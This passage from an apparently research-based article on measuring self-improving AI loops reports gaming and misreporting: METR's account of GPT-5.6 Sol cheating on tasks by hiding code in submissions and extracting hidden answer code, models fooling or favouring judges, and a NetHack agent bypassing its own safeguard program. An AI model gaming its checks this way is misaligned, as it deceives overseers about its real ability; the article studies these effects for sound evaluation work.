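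That experiment changed the weights, but Zhou got a similar result without training. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, it accepted about 47%, and 27% passed the hidden tests. When it could choose from all 16, it accepted about 88% of its choices, but only 29% passed. Part of the rise in acceptance is automatic, because the model needs to accept only one of the 16 programs. But its choices were hardly better than programs picked at random.

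Incorrect tests can also mislead a loop. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added incorrect test cases to the feedback that models received on their programs. In one example, the first program was correct and passed all 16 hidden tests. The model then received a failed test with a wrong expected answer and changed the program to satisfy it, and the new program failed most of the hidden tests. Both open and proprietary models abandoned correct programs in this way. Training on examples with false feedback made the models more robust, though Chen and colleagues still consider the problem significant.

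### Three readings of one model

Gaming can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, using a program that lets the model act, see the results and act again. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with that program (METR, 2026).

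METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
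|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

None of the three choices is neutral. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

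METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. It also points out that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is partly a property of the set-up. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR writes that this did not change its conclusions.)

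### Do judges favour their own work?

In many loops, the same model writes and judges. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than equally good ones from elsewhere. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that this tendency grows with a model's ability to recognise its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offers a simpler explanation. Compared with human raters, model judges gave higher ratings to text they could easily predict, whoever had written it, and a model can usually predict its own text easily.

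A model may also rate its own work higher because the work is better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by using requirements that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or passing a unit test. They looked only at failures and asked how often the judge passed them anyway:

```
self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes
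                        / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes
```

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, most of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. This high ratio is less serious than it looks, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct and it rarely passed other models' failures. On simple instructions such as the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

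Some of this bias may be shared error more than favouritism. A model that misreads a problem when it writes a program may misread it the same way when it checks the program. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists after controlling for difficulty. The distinction hardly matters for a loop, because either way the judge misses mistakes it is supposed to catch.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's choices without knowing whose they were. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average scores. The overall preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave most of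 their ratings on two neighbouring points of the scale.

The self-preference returned when the prompt labeled each choice with a source. The same choices averaged about 4.9 out of 7 when labeled as the judge's "own selection" and about 4.5 when attributed to another language model. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, whether or not it was true. Prompts in these loops often refer to "your previous answer", so leaving out that phrase is a simple precaution. It can't remove a preference for familiar text, which this experiment couldn't test because the models didn't write any text.

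### Defences and their limits

Using a separate judge removes some of these problems. Pombal and colleagues had the largest judge from each of five model families vote on whether an output met a requirement. The vote was at least as accurate as each judge alone and reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. However, different judges can share a bias toward plausible answers. Zhou found that a panel of three judges from different families accepted between 55% and 65% of the trained model's wrong answers, even though all three had to approve. When Zhou trained the model against the panel, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel was also fooled more often.

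When the judge had to write down its own answer before considering the proposed one, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers, down from 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer and reject if unsure. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, far more than the handicapped model it was checking. On the coding problems, the same rule helped a larger judge but made the 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays.

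A developer can hide the score from the model so that it can't tailor its outputs to it. Zhou's correct answers and Chen and colleagues' hidden tests revealed failures that the visible feedback had missed. Hiding the score is less reliable with a capable agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tried to uncover METR's hidden tests. A loop that can rewrite its own code may also be able to change the check. Even if the model never sees the score, a program that uses it to choose between outputs is still optimising it. The developer therefore needs at least one measure that the loop doesn't use to make decisions.

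Even a loop with no score can make its work worse. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for rice farmers from an analysis of 28 Japanese fields. It then revised the advice ten times, running new analyses before each revision. Twelve crop scientists and 14 model judges scored all 11 versions in random order, on seven criteria with a scale of 1 to 7. The averages were:

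| Scored by | First version | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Model judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The early revisions were useful. The first version recommended shallow flooding in hot periods, and by round 3 the advice included water depths and temperature thresholds. Later versions became long and complicated, and by the end the agent had produced 93 figures. The scientists thought the last version was worse than the first, but the model judges rated it better. A program that used those judges to choose between the two would have picked the wrong one.

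Using several measures makes such changes easier to see. In the rice study, conciseness scores fell, while specificity scores rose and then fell. Scores for attention to costs rose almost throughout, although the data contained no costs and the agent was inventing its economic reasoning. An extra measure is therefore useful only if it distinguishes real content from invented content. In the essay experiment, one judge scored every rubric item, and most of the scores were inflated together. A toxicity check on the tweets would add more, because it measures something that engagement leaves out.

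People can measure a judge's error by scoring a fixed sample of outputs themselves. In the rice study, the judges' scores were 1.4 to 2.3 points too high on every criterion, but the judges mostly ranked the versions in the same order as the scientists. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of programs, before and after a model had tidied them up. Both usually preferred the tidied version, but the judge reported an improvement 2.8 times as large as the rater did. With only one rater, we can't be sure which of the two was wrong, but a developer who checked only whether they agreed on the ranking would have missed the difference.

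A fixed sample can also go out of date as the loop's outputs change. Zhou's judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% after it, because the wrong answers had become more convincing. A correction based on the early answers would have been much too small for the later ones. In a long loop, people need to score some recent outputs as well.

Early stopping limits how far the score can diverge from the goal. In the rice study, stopping at round 3 would have kept the whole gain. A judge can help decide when to stop, even if its scores are too high. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared refinement with and without a judge that could reject a revision and end the process. Without the judge, the ninth answer beat the sixth only 40% of the time, but with it, later answers tended to be better. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports that tuning how strongly a program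 optimizes an imperfect score works better than taking the highest-scoring output.

The right stopping point differs between models and tasks, and the scores from a judge inside the loop may not show where it is. GPT-3.5's judge scored the last essays about the same as the ones before them, though human readers thought the last ones were worse. With GPT-4, the human scores were still rising in the later rounds, so a developer who stopped after one revision because of the GPT-3.5 results would have missed those gains.

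## How can a real gain be told from an apparent one?

When the success rate of a loop with memory rises over several hundred tasks, the memory may be helping. But the rise could also be due to chance, or the developer may have picked out the highest point. The tasks may have become easier, or the judge more lenient. The loop may have used more computation or stored the answers, and the developer may have repaired it along the way. Ruling out each of these explanations requires a different control.

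### Chance and the best checkpoint

Two identical runs rarely get the same score. Repeating the whole run several times, each time from an empty memory, shows whether a gain is larger than this variation. Repeating only the final test shows how much the score varies for one memory, but it misses the differences between runs that arise because an early lesson can affect everything after it. Three runs of 800 tasks each therefore give three independent results for the loop, not 2,400.

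Many studies lack this control. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, including some that retrain the model. Of these, 60% tested the system on tasks not used for selection, but only 22% tested two or more complete reruns. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the shares were 45% and 14%.

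Picking the best checkpoint of a run inflates its score, just as keeping the highest-scoring draft does. Suppose the developer saves the memory at 20 checkpoints and tests each one, but nothing has improved. The scores vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

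```
expected excess of the best checkpoint = 1.87 * 2 = 3.7 points
```

If a loop's true success rate stays at 60% and each of 20 checkpoints is tested on a fresh sample of 600 tasks, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 2 points, and the best checkpoint will score about 63.7%. With samples of 100 tasks, the standard deviation is 4.9 points, and the best checkpoint exceeds the average by about 9 points.

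Other summaries that count only upward movement have the same problem. *S3Gym* (2026), a benchmark of seven games, reports the average score, the maximum score, and the area of the curve that lies above the first score. If scores are as noisy as in the example and there is no improvement, each later score still adds 1.1 points to that area on average, because scores below the first count as zero. The maximum is also biased upward, so the average is the only one of the three without this problem.

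Many loops keep a change whenever it scores better. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and solving school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of items. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out items. With 16 items for selection, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

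Such loops can still produce real gains. When Qwen3.5-4B started from a one-sentence instruction, its held-out accuracy at sorting questions rose by 37 to 39 points, nearly all of it in the first round. When it started from a competent instruction and used 16 selection items, the reported gains were 12.5 points on questions and 14.1 on bank queries, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on questions and did not change on bank queries. Hu and Tang found the same bias in GEPA, a program for improving prompts. Its reported gain on the question task was 38.8 points, while the real gain was 19.2.

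Choosing the checkpoint on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another controls for selection bias. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the budget of a loop with 16 selection items, and removed the average bias. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still too large to confirm a gain of 3 points. Stricter rules for accepting changes, which they also tested, did not reliably improve whole runs.

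### Easier tasks early or late

The success rate of an agent with no memory can still rise or fall if the difficulty of the tasks changes. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of their no-memory agent along the default order of three task sequences. In two of them, the rate started near 75% and fell below 40% after about 150 tasks. If the same tasks had come in the reverse order, the rate would have nearly doubled without any learning.

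To correct for difficulty, a developer can run the no-memory agent on the same tasks in the same order and subtract its results. But order can also affect what the loop learns, because easy early tasks may produce sound lessons that help with later ones. Testing for this requires building memories from several random orders. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) did this with five orders of a set of programming problems, then froze the memories and measured accuracy with each one on separate test problems.

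### Extra computation

A loop usually makes more model calls than a single attempt, so it can score higher through repetition alone. In *Hippo* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, working without memory on four WebArena sites, completed 64.3% of tasks per attempt but 73.6% at least once in eight attempts. A loop that tries each task eight times and can recognise success could therefore report a gain of about nine points without learning anything. If every task had the same 64.3% chance of success, though, eight attempts would have solved nearly all of them. Instead, the model mostly failed the same tasks repeatedly, so a useful memory could still improve its results.

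An equal-compute comparison gives the simpler method the same budget and the same feedback as the loop. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this comparison for loops that rewrite an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. (This is a different team from those behind the paraphrasing and shopping-memory studies.) They used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a budget of five attempts or revisions. The success rates, averaged over three models with two runs each, were:

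| Method | Without tests | With tests, single score | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | not reported |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Successive revisions of the answer | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness revised across all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness revised for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

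The middle column exaggerates the advantage of independent attempts over the harness revised across all tasks. Independent attempts counted as a success if any of the five passed the tests, while the revised harness had only one final attempt. When any success in five counts for both, the gap falls from 12.3 points to 3. Still, the revised harness raised the success rate of a single attempt by only 2.1 points, on the same tasks used to revise it. Wang and colleagues also tested revised harnesses on separate tasks and found limited transfer, although harness revision did better in long games.

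Simple sampling has also matched more elaborate loops in code evolution, where a model repeatedly modifies programs chosen by score. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gave each method a $20 budget for each of nine mathematical problems. Sampling programs independently matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A simple loop that showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so these counts could easily change on a rerun.

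In another experiment, feedback from earlier attempts did help when every method had the same number of proposals. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while the evolutionary methods kept improving. These scores come from the 16 recordings used for selection, so they are evidence of better search but could overstate the gain on new recordings.

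The result can also depend on the size of the budget and how a method uses it. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three search strategies on five tasks, varying the number of fresh starts and the number of iterations after each. On one task, the strategy that came last with one start came first with forty. A comparison at a single budget may therefore favour a method only because it suits that budget.

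Equal compute is harder to define for a memory that the agent will reuse. If building the memory takes 1,000 attempts, that adds 10 attempts per task when it is used for 100 later tasks, but only 0.01 per task when it is used for 100,000. A study should therefore report the compute used to build the memory separately from the compute used on each later task.

### Answers in the memory

A memory can raise the score on a task by storing its answer. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) reports results separately for the tasks its tips came from and for unseen tasks. On one set of tasks that had supplied tips, the tips raised the share completed by 12.3 percentage points. Such a gain is useful if users keep making the same requests, but it doesn't show that the agent can handle new ones.

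Held-out tasks test whether a gain is real if they differ enough from the tasks that produced the memory. "Find the cheapest red shoes" and "find the cheapest blue shoes" belong on the same side of the split, since a stored procedure for one nearly solves the other.

A gain on held-out tasks doesn't show that the memory's contents caused it, because any extra text might change how the model behaves. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested this with agents that save notes when their prompt fills up. The researchers copied each attempt just after the program first cleared the prompt. One copy kept its notes, one had them erased, and one received notes of similar length from another task in the same environment. Erasing the notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and swapping them lowered it by 11.5.

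Most of the benefit therefore came from details of the current task, but shopping was an exception. Swapping the notes lowered performance by at most 16.7 points in any of the four environments, while erasing them in shopping lowered it by 29.4. Notes about a different shopping task thus kept at least 12.7 points of the benefit, perhaps because they described how the shop worked. These agents had been trained to use notes, and the notes concerned a task in progress, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to lessons carried between tasks.

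*Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) compares hiding the text that supports an answer with hiding an equally long passage elsewhere. A developer can test a single lesson in a similar way, by deleting it from one copy of the lesson list and deleting an unrelated lesson of the same length from another. If both deletions have the same effect, the content of the tested lesson probably doesn't matter.

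### A changed judge

A score can rise because the scoring changed. A provider may update the model that judges the outputs, or a developer may rewrite the judge's instructions halfway through. To check for this, developers can save every output and have one fixed judge rescore them all at the end, in random order and with nothing to show which came first. If the first outputs originally scored 6, but old and new outputs both score 7 in the final round, the scoring has become more lenient and the work is no better.

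The final judge should also differ from the one that guided the loop because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a shared mistake would affect both scores.

Automatic tests can be wrong too. Ye and colleagues describe a WebArena task that asked how much a customer had spent on a certain day. The agent correctly answered "$0.00", but the test looked for "0" as a separate word and marked the answer wrong. The agent then saved a lesson about checking other accounts for missing orders. Developers can catch such errors by reading a sample of failures before using them to build a memory.

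### Human intervention

People can improve a loop by how they set up the problem, even if they never touch its outputs. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on packing circles into a square. It found the best known result in all three runs with an expert's hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. Three runs each are too few to be sure that the hints helped, since four successes in six runs would fall this way one time in five even if the hints made no difference.

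The effect was clearer on another of the nine problems, where lower values are better. All the methods improved the known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all reached 0.3482 after the researchers reformulated the problem. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new formulation, and the choice of search method made no difference.

When comparing loops, developers should give every method the same hints and problem formulation. They should also record each change they make during a run, then repeat the experiment without intervening. If they can't avoid intervening, the result applies to the loop and its developer together.

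### Two memory methods, tested again

The re-test by Ye and colleagues applied several of these controls at once. They ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank with GPT-5-mini on WebArena, on VisualWebArena (web tasks that involve images) and on SCUBA (tasks in customer management software). They repeated every experiment three times and used two shuffled orders on the first two benchmarks. The average success rates were:

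| Benchmark and order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, first shuffle | | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, second shuffle | | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | | 52.9% | 56.4% |
| SCUBA, default | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

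ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena had a p-value of 0.23. If the memory had no effect, about 23% of such experiments would still show a difference at least this large. With three more runs, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07. The gain may be real, but six runs per method were not enough to establish it.

The average loss of 4.5 points in the shuffled orders is larger, but ReasoningBank did slightly better in those orders on VisualWebArena. The tables also give only one no-memory result per benchmark. This is enough only if order doesn't affect an agent without memory. That should be true if the program resets the websites between tasks, but no-memory runs in the shuffled orders would have checked it.

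Memory also seemed to make results less predictable. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons, which covered two methods and 12 task categories. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. But a standard deviation from three runs is imprecise, and both methods share the same baseline. On SCUBA's administrator tasks, the baseline's standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so both methods looked far more variable. With two other models on WebArena, there was no clear pattern, as ReasoningBank increased the variation in 7 of 12 and 5 of 12 comparisons.

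The map tasks showed one way runs can diverge. When the map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the driving distance from the straight-line distance. This occasionally gave an accepted answer, so the agent saved the method. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent retrieved and used the method in later tasks.

Better models may also have less to gain from these memories. The original ReasoningBank study reported 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, up from 46.7% without memory. Ye and colleagues got 55.3% on the same number of tasks without any memory, using a newer model and a different program around it. But the model isn't the whole explanation, because when they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 812 tasks, ReasoningBank raised its score by only 2 points, compared with 7.2 in the original study.

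They also found that the model often wrote lessons without knowing enough about the task. For example, it recommended programming interfaces the agent couldn't use. When they gave it the scoring criteria, error messages from the websites, and clearer instructions about what the agent could do, scores rose by 2.9 points in the first shuffled order and 1.1 in the second, but both remained below the no-memory result. They put the recovery at 31% of the loss. When calculated from their success rates, it is about 44% of the gap to the no-memory agent, or 33% of the gap to ReasoningBank in the default order.

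The paper's appendix has a more positive result. Synapse, a method that puts records of past attempts into the prompt, raised the success rate on SCUBA from 29.7% to 33.2%, more than either of the two main methods did. This fits the earlier evidence for keeping records.

### Auditing a loop that ran 260 times

*How i'm building my ai system, how it's going so far*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a loop with almost none of these controls. The author wanted a program that would improve itself without being told what improvement meant. At each iteration, the program sends Claude Sonnet a prompt of about 15,000 tokens. The prompt includes a description of the system, the results of the previous iteration, recent memories, summaries written by other model calls, and a history of the system's performance metrics. The model chooses what to do next, and the program does it. The author reports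 260 iterations, with log entries from December 2024 and January 2025.

The author measured improvement by how much text the loop could process coherently at once. This rose from between 3,000 and 9,000 tokens to 15,000, but the author also had to step in to keep the loop coherent. The author writes that without a section for predictions, the loop focused too much on its metrics and "began over-optimising".

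The record supports a modest engineering claim. After many changes by the author and the loop, the model gave replies that seemed coherent to the author from a longer prompt. This doesn't show that the model gained an ability, because its weights were fixed and it could presumably have read 15,000 tokens from the start. The prompt may have become better organised, but we can't tell how much of this was the loop's work. The stronger claims each lack a comparison:

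| Claim | Evidence in the post | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The loop can handle more text | A longer prompt that the author found coherent | The same questions with early and late prompts, scored without knowing which is which |
| Two memory formats are better than one | The author saw a "massive" improvement in coherence | Copies of one saved state with one format and with both |
| Predictions reduced the focus on metrics | The author's account of the change | Copies of the earlier loop with and without predictions |
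| The system improved itself with some nudging | 260 iterations, including the author's repairs | Copies without repairs, and the author's changes without the accumulated memory |

The model also used the metrics in its notes about itself. In a memory saved on 30 December, it took stable compression and growing token usage as signs of "effective cognitive architecture scaling". Later iterations could build on such notes, as with the milestones that Szeider's agents recorded.

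Adding predictions may well have helped. The author had the loop record how its predictions turned out, which could have given it something to check besides its own metrics. But the post contains no separate measure of the goal, so we can't confirm that the loop over-optimised. There is also some doubt about whether the predictions helped, because an entry from 2 January still discusses token usage and how much of the prompt concerns emotion, although the memory from 30 December already mentions the prediction system. That is only one entry, and the author chose it to illustrate something else, so it can't show whether the predictions helped.

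The author acknowledged most of these limits, calling the measure rough and writing that "better" is very difficult to define. The author also saved all the data under version control, which makes a proper test possible. Someone could restore the loop to its state before the predictions, make 20 copies, and add predictions to ten of them. After each copy had run for 20 iterations without intervention, a reader who didn't know which copies had predictions could count how many of each copy's actions concerned metrics. The test would take 400 iterations and at most about 6 million input tokens. It would also need the same version of Claude Sonnet, which may no longer be available.

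### A protocol to run

The following design tests whether a memory helps with new tasks. It uses 812 tasks, the number in WebArena, but the same steps work with other task sets.

1. Before the first run, write down the main measure, the smallest gain that would matter, the number of runs, and how to count crashes and cheating.
2. Put 400 tasks in a learning set and keep 412 as held-out tasks, with close variants on the same side. Use only learning tasks to adjust prompts or settings.
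3. Start each run with an empty memory and a new random order of the learning tasks. Do not edit the memory during the run.
4. Freeze the memory after task 400, even if an earlier version looked better, and test it on the held-out tasks. Restore the same memory before each task so that nothing carries over.
5. Score all the outputs with the same fixed test or judge, without showing it which arm they came from.

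Each run needs four arms on the held-out tasks:

| Arm | Memory in the prompt | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Own memory | The memory from this run | 1 |
| Memory removed | None | 1 |
| Memory swapped | One of similar length from unrelated tasks | 1 |
| Equal compute | None | 2 |

The equal-compute arm gets two attempts per task because the loop makes 812 in total, 400 to build the memory and 412 to use it. The model has to choose between its two answers without seeing the test result, since the agent with memory doesn't see it either. If writing lessons or reading a long memory adds much compute beyond these attempts, the equal-compute arm should get more attempts.

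The number of runs needed depends on how much the gain varies from run to run. As a rough guide, if scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, an experiment needs about 17 runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes about four runs per arm. A few pilot runs can give an estimate of the standard deviation. Ye and colleagues paid about $25 for 812 attempts with GPT-5-mini. At that price, 17 runs of this design would cost about $1,300, plus the cost of writing the lessons and building the swapped memories.

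Fixing the number of runs in advance matters because results fluctuate as they come in. Someone who checks them at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will find a false gain about 14% of the time. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before their main study. An apparent loss on bank queries in three early runs did not recur in the eight planned ones. In a later experiment, they added four runs after seeing the first results and labelled the combined analysis exploratory. Researchers who need more data can do the same or repeat the experiment with a new plan.

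If the agent does better with its own memory than with none, but equally well with a swapped one, the gain probably comes from general advice or the longer prompt. If its own memory beats both, but not the same compute spent on extra attempts, the lessons work but have no advantage at this scale. The memory could still be worth building if the agent will use it for thousands of tasks. A gain that appears only on the tasks the agent learned from suggests that the memory is storing their answers.

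The result should include an interval that reflects variation between runs and between tasks. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* warns that an interval containing zero does not rule out an effect. A gain of 1 point with an interval from -1 to 3 is compatible with slight harm, no effect or a useful improvement. A developer who needs to know which would need to run a larger experiment.

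## When do these loops get better at new tasks?

Some loops raise their scores on held-out tasks by a wide margin. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta, tested frozen models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models played games, revised a stored set of notes and programs, and then played new games whose moves and results never entered the memory. Over 20 rounds of revision, the strongest model at chess raised its score from 37.5% to 73.3%.

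### Learning chess by writing a chess program

Each game starts with a fresh prompt, and only the memory carries over. It can hold Python programs, strategies and notes. After the training games, the same model reads the records and has up to 50 calls to revise the memory. The system accepts the new version only if its files have the right format and its code loads.

In chess, the opponent was Stockfish, a very strong program that the researchers weakened by lowering its skill level (which runs from 0 to 20) and limiting its search to 20,000 positions per move. In the harder of two settings, each round had 16 training games against levels 1 to 8, 12 held-out games against levels 3 to 8, and 12 more against level 12. A draw counted as half a win, and an unfinished game as a loss. On the held-out games against levels 3 to 8, the three models that gained most scored:

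| Model | Before any memory | Average of rounds 16 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | near 0% | 36.9% |

Several of the other five models stayed close to their starting scores, and a few got worse. Claude Opus 4.8 improved mainly in the easier setting, from 0% to 19.0%.

Each starting score comes from only 12 games, so its standard error can be as high as 14 points. The later averages are more reliable because they cover 60 games. Fable's 36-point gain is probably real, but the true gain could easily be 15 points larger or smaller.

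The models improved mostly by writing programs that played for them. In its first held-out chess games, GPT-5.6 Sol chose each move itself, and it lost one of them after losing a pawn and then a knight. In the first revision, it wrote a chess engine, a program that searches ahead for good moves. In a held-out game in round 18, the engine chose every move and won by checkmate.

Fable also wrote an engine and kept repairing it after specific failures. One training game reached the limit of 150 moves per side and scored zero, so Fable made the engine value a draw more highly as the limit approached. In a later held-out game, this change kept the engine from losing long enough for Stockfish to make a mistake, and the engine won.

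### Go, Hex and NetHack

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with Go on a 5-by-5 board and with Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The largest gains they report were:

| Game and model | Usual opponents | Stronger opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Go, Claude Fable 5 | 20% to 80% | 0% to 50% |
| Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% to 77.5% | 28.1% to 78.1% |

Gains were generally smaller or less consistent against stronger opponents than against the usual ones, although Sol's gain in Hex was larger. The games and rules were the same, so these results show transfer to a harder version of a task but not to a different task.

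Other models' scores fell in Go. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 40% to between 10% and 25% in the last rounds, though it improved substantially in Hex. Claude Opus 5 improved a lot until the final revision, when an error in one of its tools made its score drop sharply. The system checked that new code loaded, but not whether it made the agent play better.

NetHack is a long dungeon game in which the player sees only part of the world. The models played it through their makers' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, for 40 rounds of revision. Each round had ten new games, which the models played before they could learn from them. Their average scores were:

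| Model | Rounds 0 to 2 | Rounds 36 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,019 | 5,831 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

Easier games probably don't explain why Opus 5.5's score nearly tripled. The games differed between rounds, which could account for part of any change in score, but all six models played the same ten games in each round, and the other models' scores changed much less. Opus 5.5's scores also varied widely. In round 10 it averaged 9,015, and three of the ten games accounted for 69% of its total.

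One of its lessons was about prayer, which heals a character only if the character is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed too recently. Opus 5.5 had written a program that blocked risky prayers. In round 1 it bypassed the program by sending keystrokes directly, and its character died with 576 points. It then added a rule to pray only through the program. In a round 10 game it waited until the program allowed the prayer, recovered fully and finished with 25,822 points. Later agents still sometimes ignored the rule and died.

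A saved tool can also hold an agent back. GPT-5.6 Sol's route planner treated an open door as a wall, because NetHack draws both with the same character. The agent declared the level sealed and finished with 119 points. In the same game, Opus 5.5's program also got stuck at the door, but the agent used a built-in travel command to get past it.

### Gain per dollar of learning

A high final score may come from a strong start or a large learning budget. Singh and colleagues therefore also measure plasticity, the gain in held-out score per unit of learning cost:

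```
plasticity = (held-out score now - held-out score at start) / learning cost
```

The cost covers the model calls for playing the training games and revising the memory, including rejected revisions. Once a model has stopped improving, further rounds add cost but no gain, so plasticity falls the longer the experiment runs. To avoid this, the main version of the measure fits a curve to the scores and stops near the point where it levels off:

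```
fitted score at cost C = start + rise * C^h / (C^h + H^h)
```

Here `H` is the cost at which the model has made half of its total gain, and `h` controls the shape of the curve. The calculation stops at the first round where the curve has made 90% of its rise.

For Opus 5.5 in NetHack, the fitted rise was 68.95 points on a rescaled score. The curve passed 90% of this in round 11, with a gain of 66.25 points at a cost of $1,072.73:

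```
66.25 / 1,072.73 = 0.0618 points per dollar, or about 62 per $1,000
```

A score of 66.25 points is about 4,180 on the game's own scale. The result depends on how the researchers rescaled the score, so it isn't comparable with the board-game figures, which are in percentage points.

For chess, Go and Hex combined, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, Opus 5 gained 233, Fable gained 57 and Opus 4.8 gained 14. Fable still reached the highest score. The gains per dollar also depend on what each company charges, so halving a model's price would double its plasticity without any change in how it learned. Because the fitted curve can only rise, a late collapse such as Opus 5's in Go has little effect on the result.

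### Notes that were missing, unused or not enough

To find out why some models failed to improve, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also one of the chess players, sorted the mistakes in the board games into three groups. In the first, nothing in the memory addressed the mistake. In the second, the memory contained a relevant note or program, but the agent hadn't used it. In the third, the agent used it and still went wrong. A note or program counted as used only if the logs recorded the agent reading or running it.

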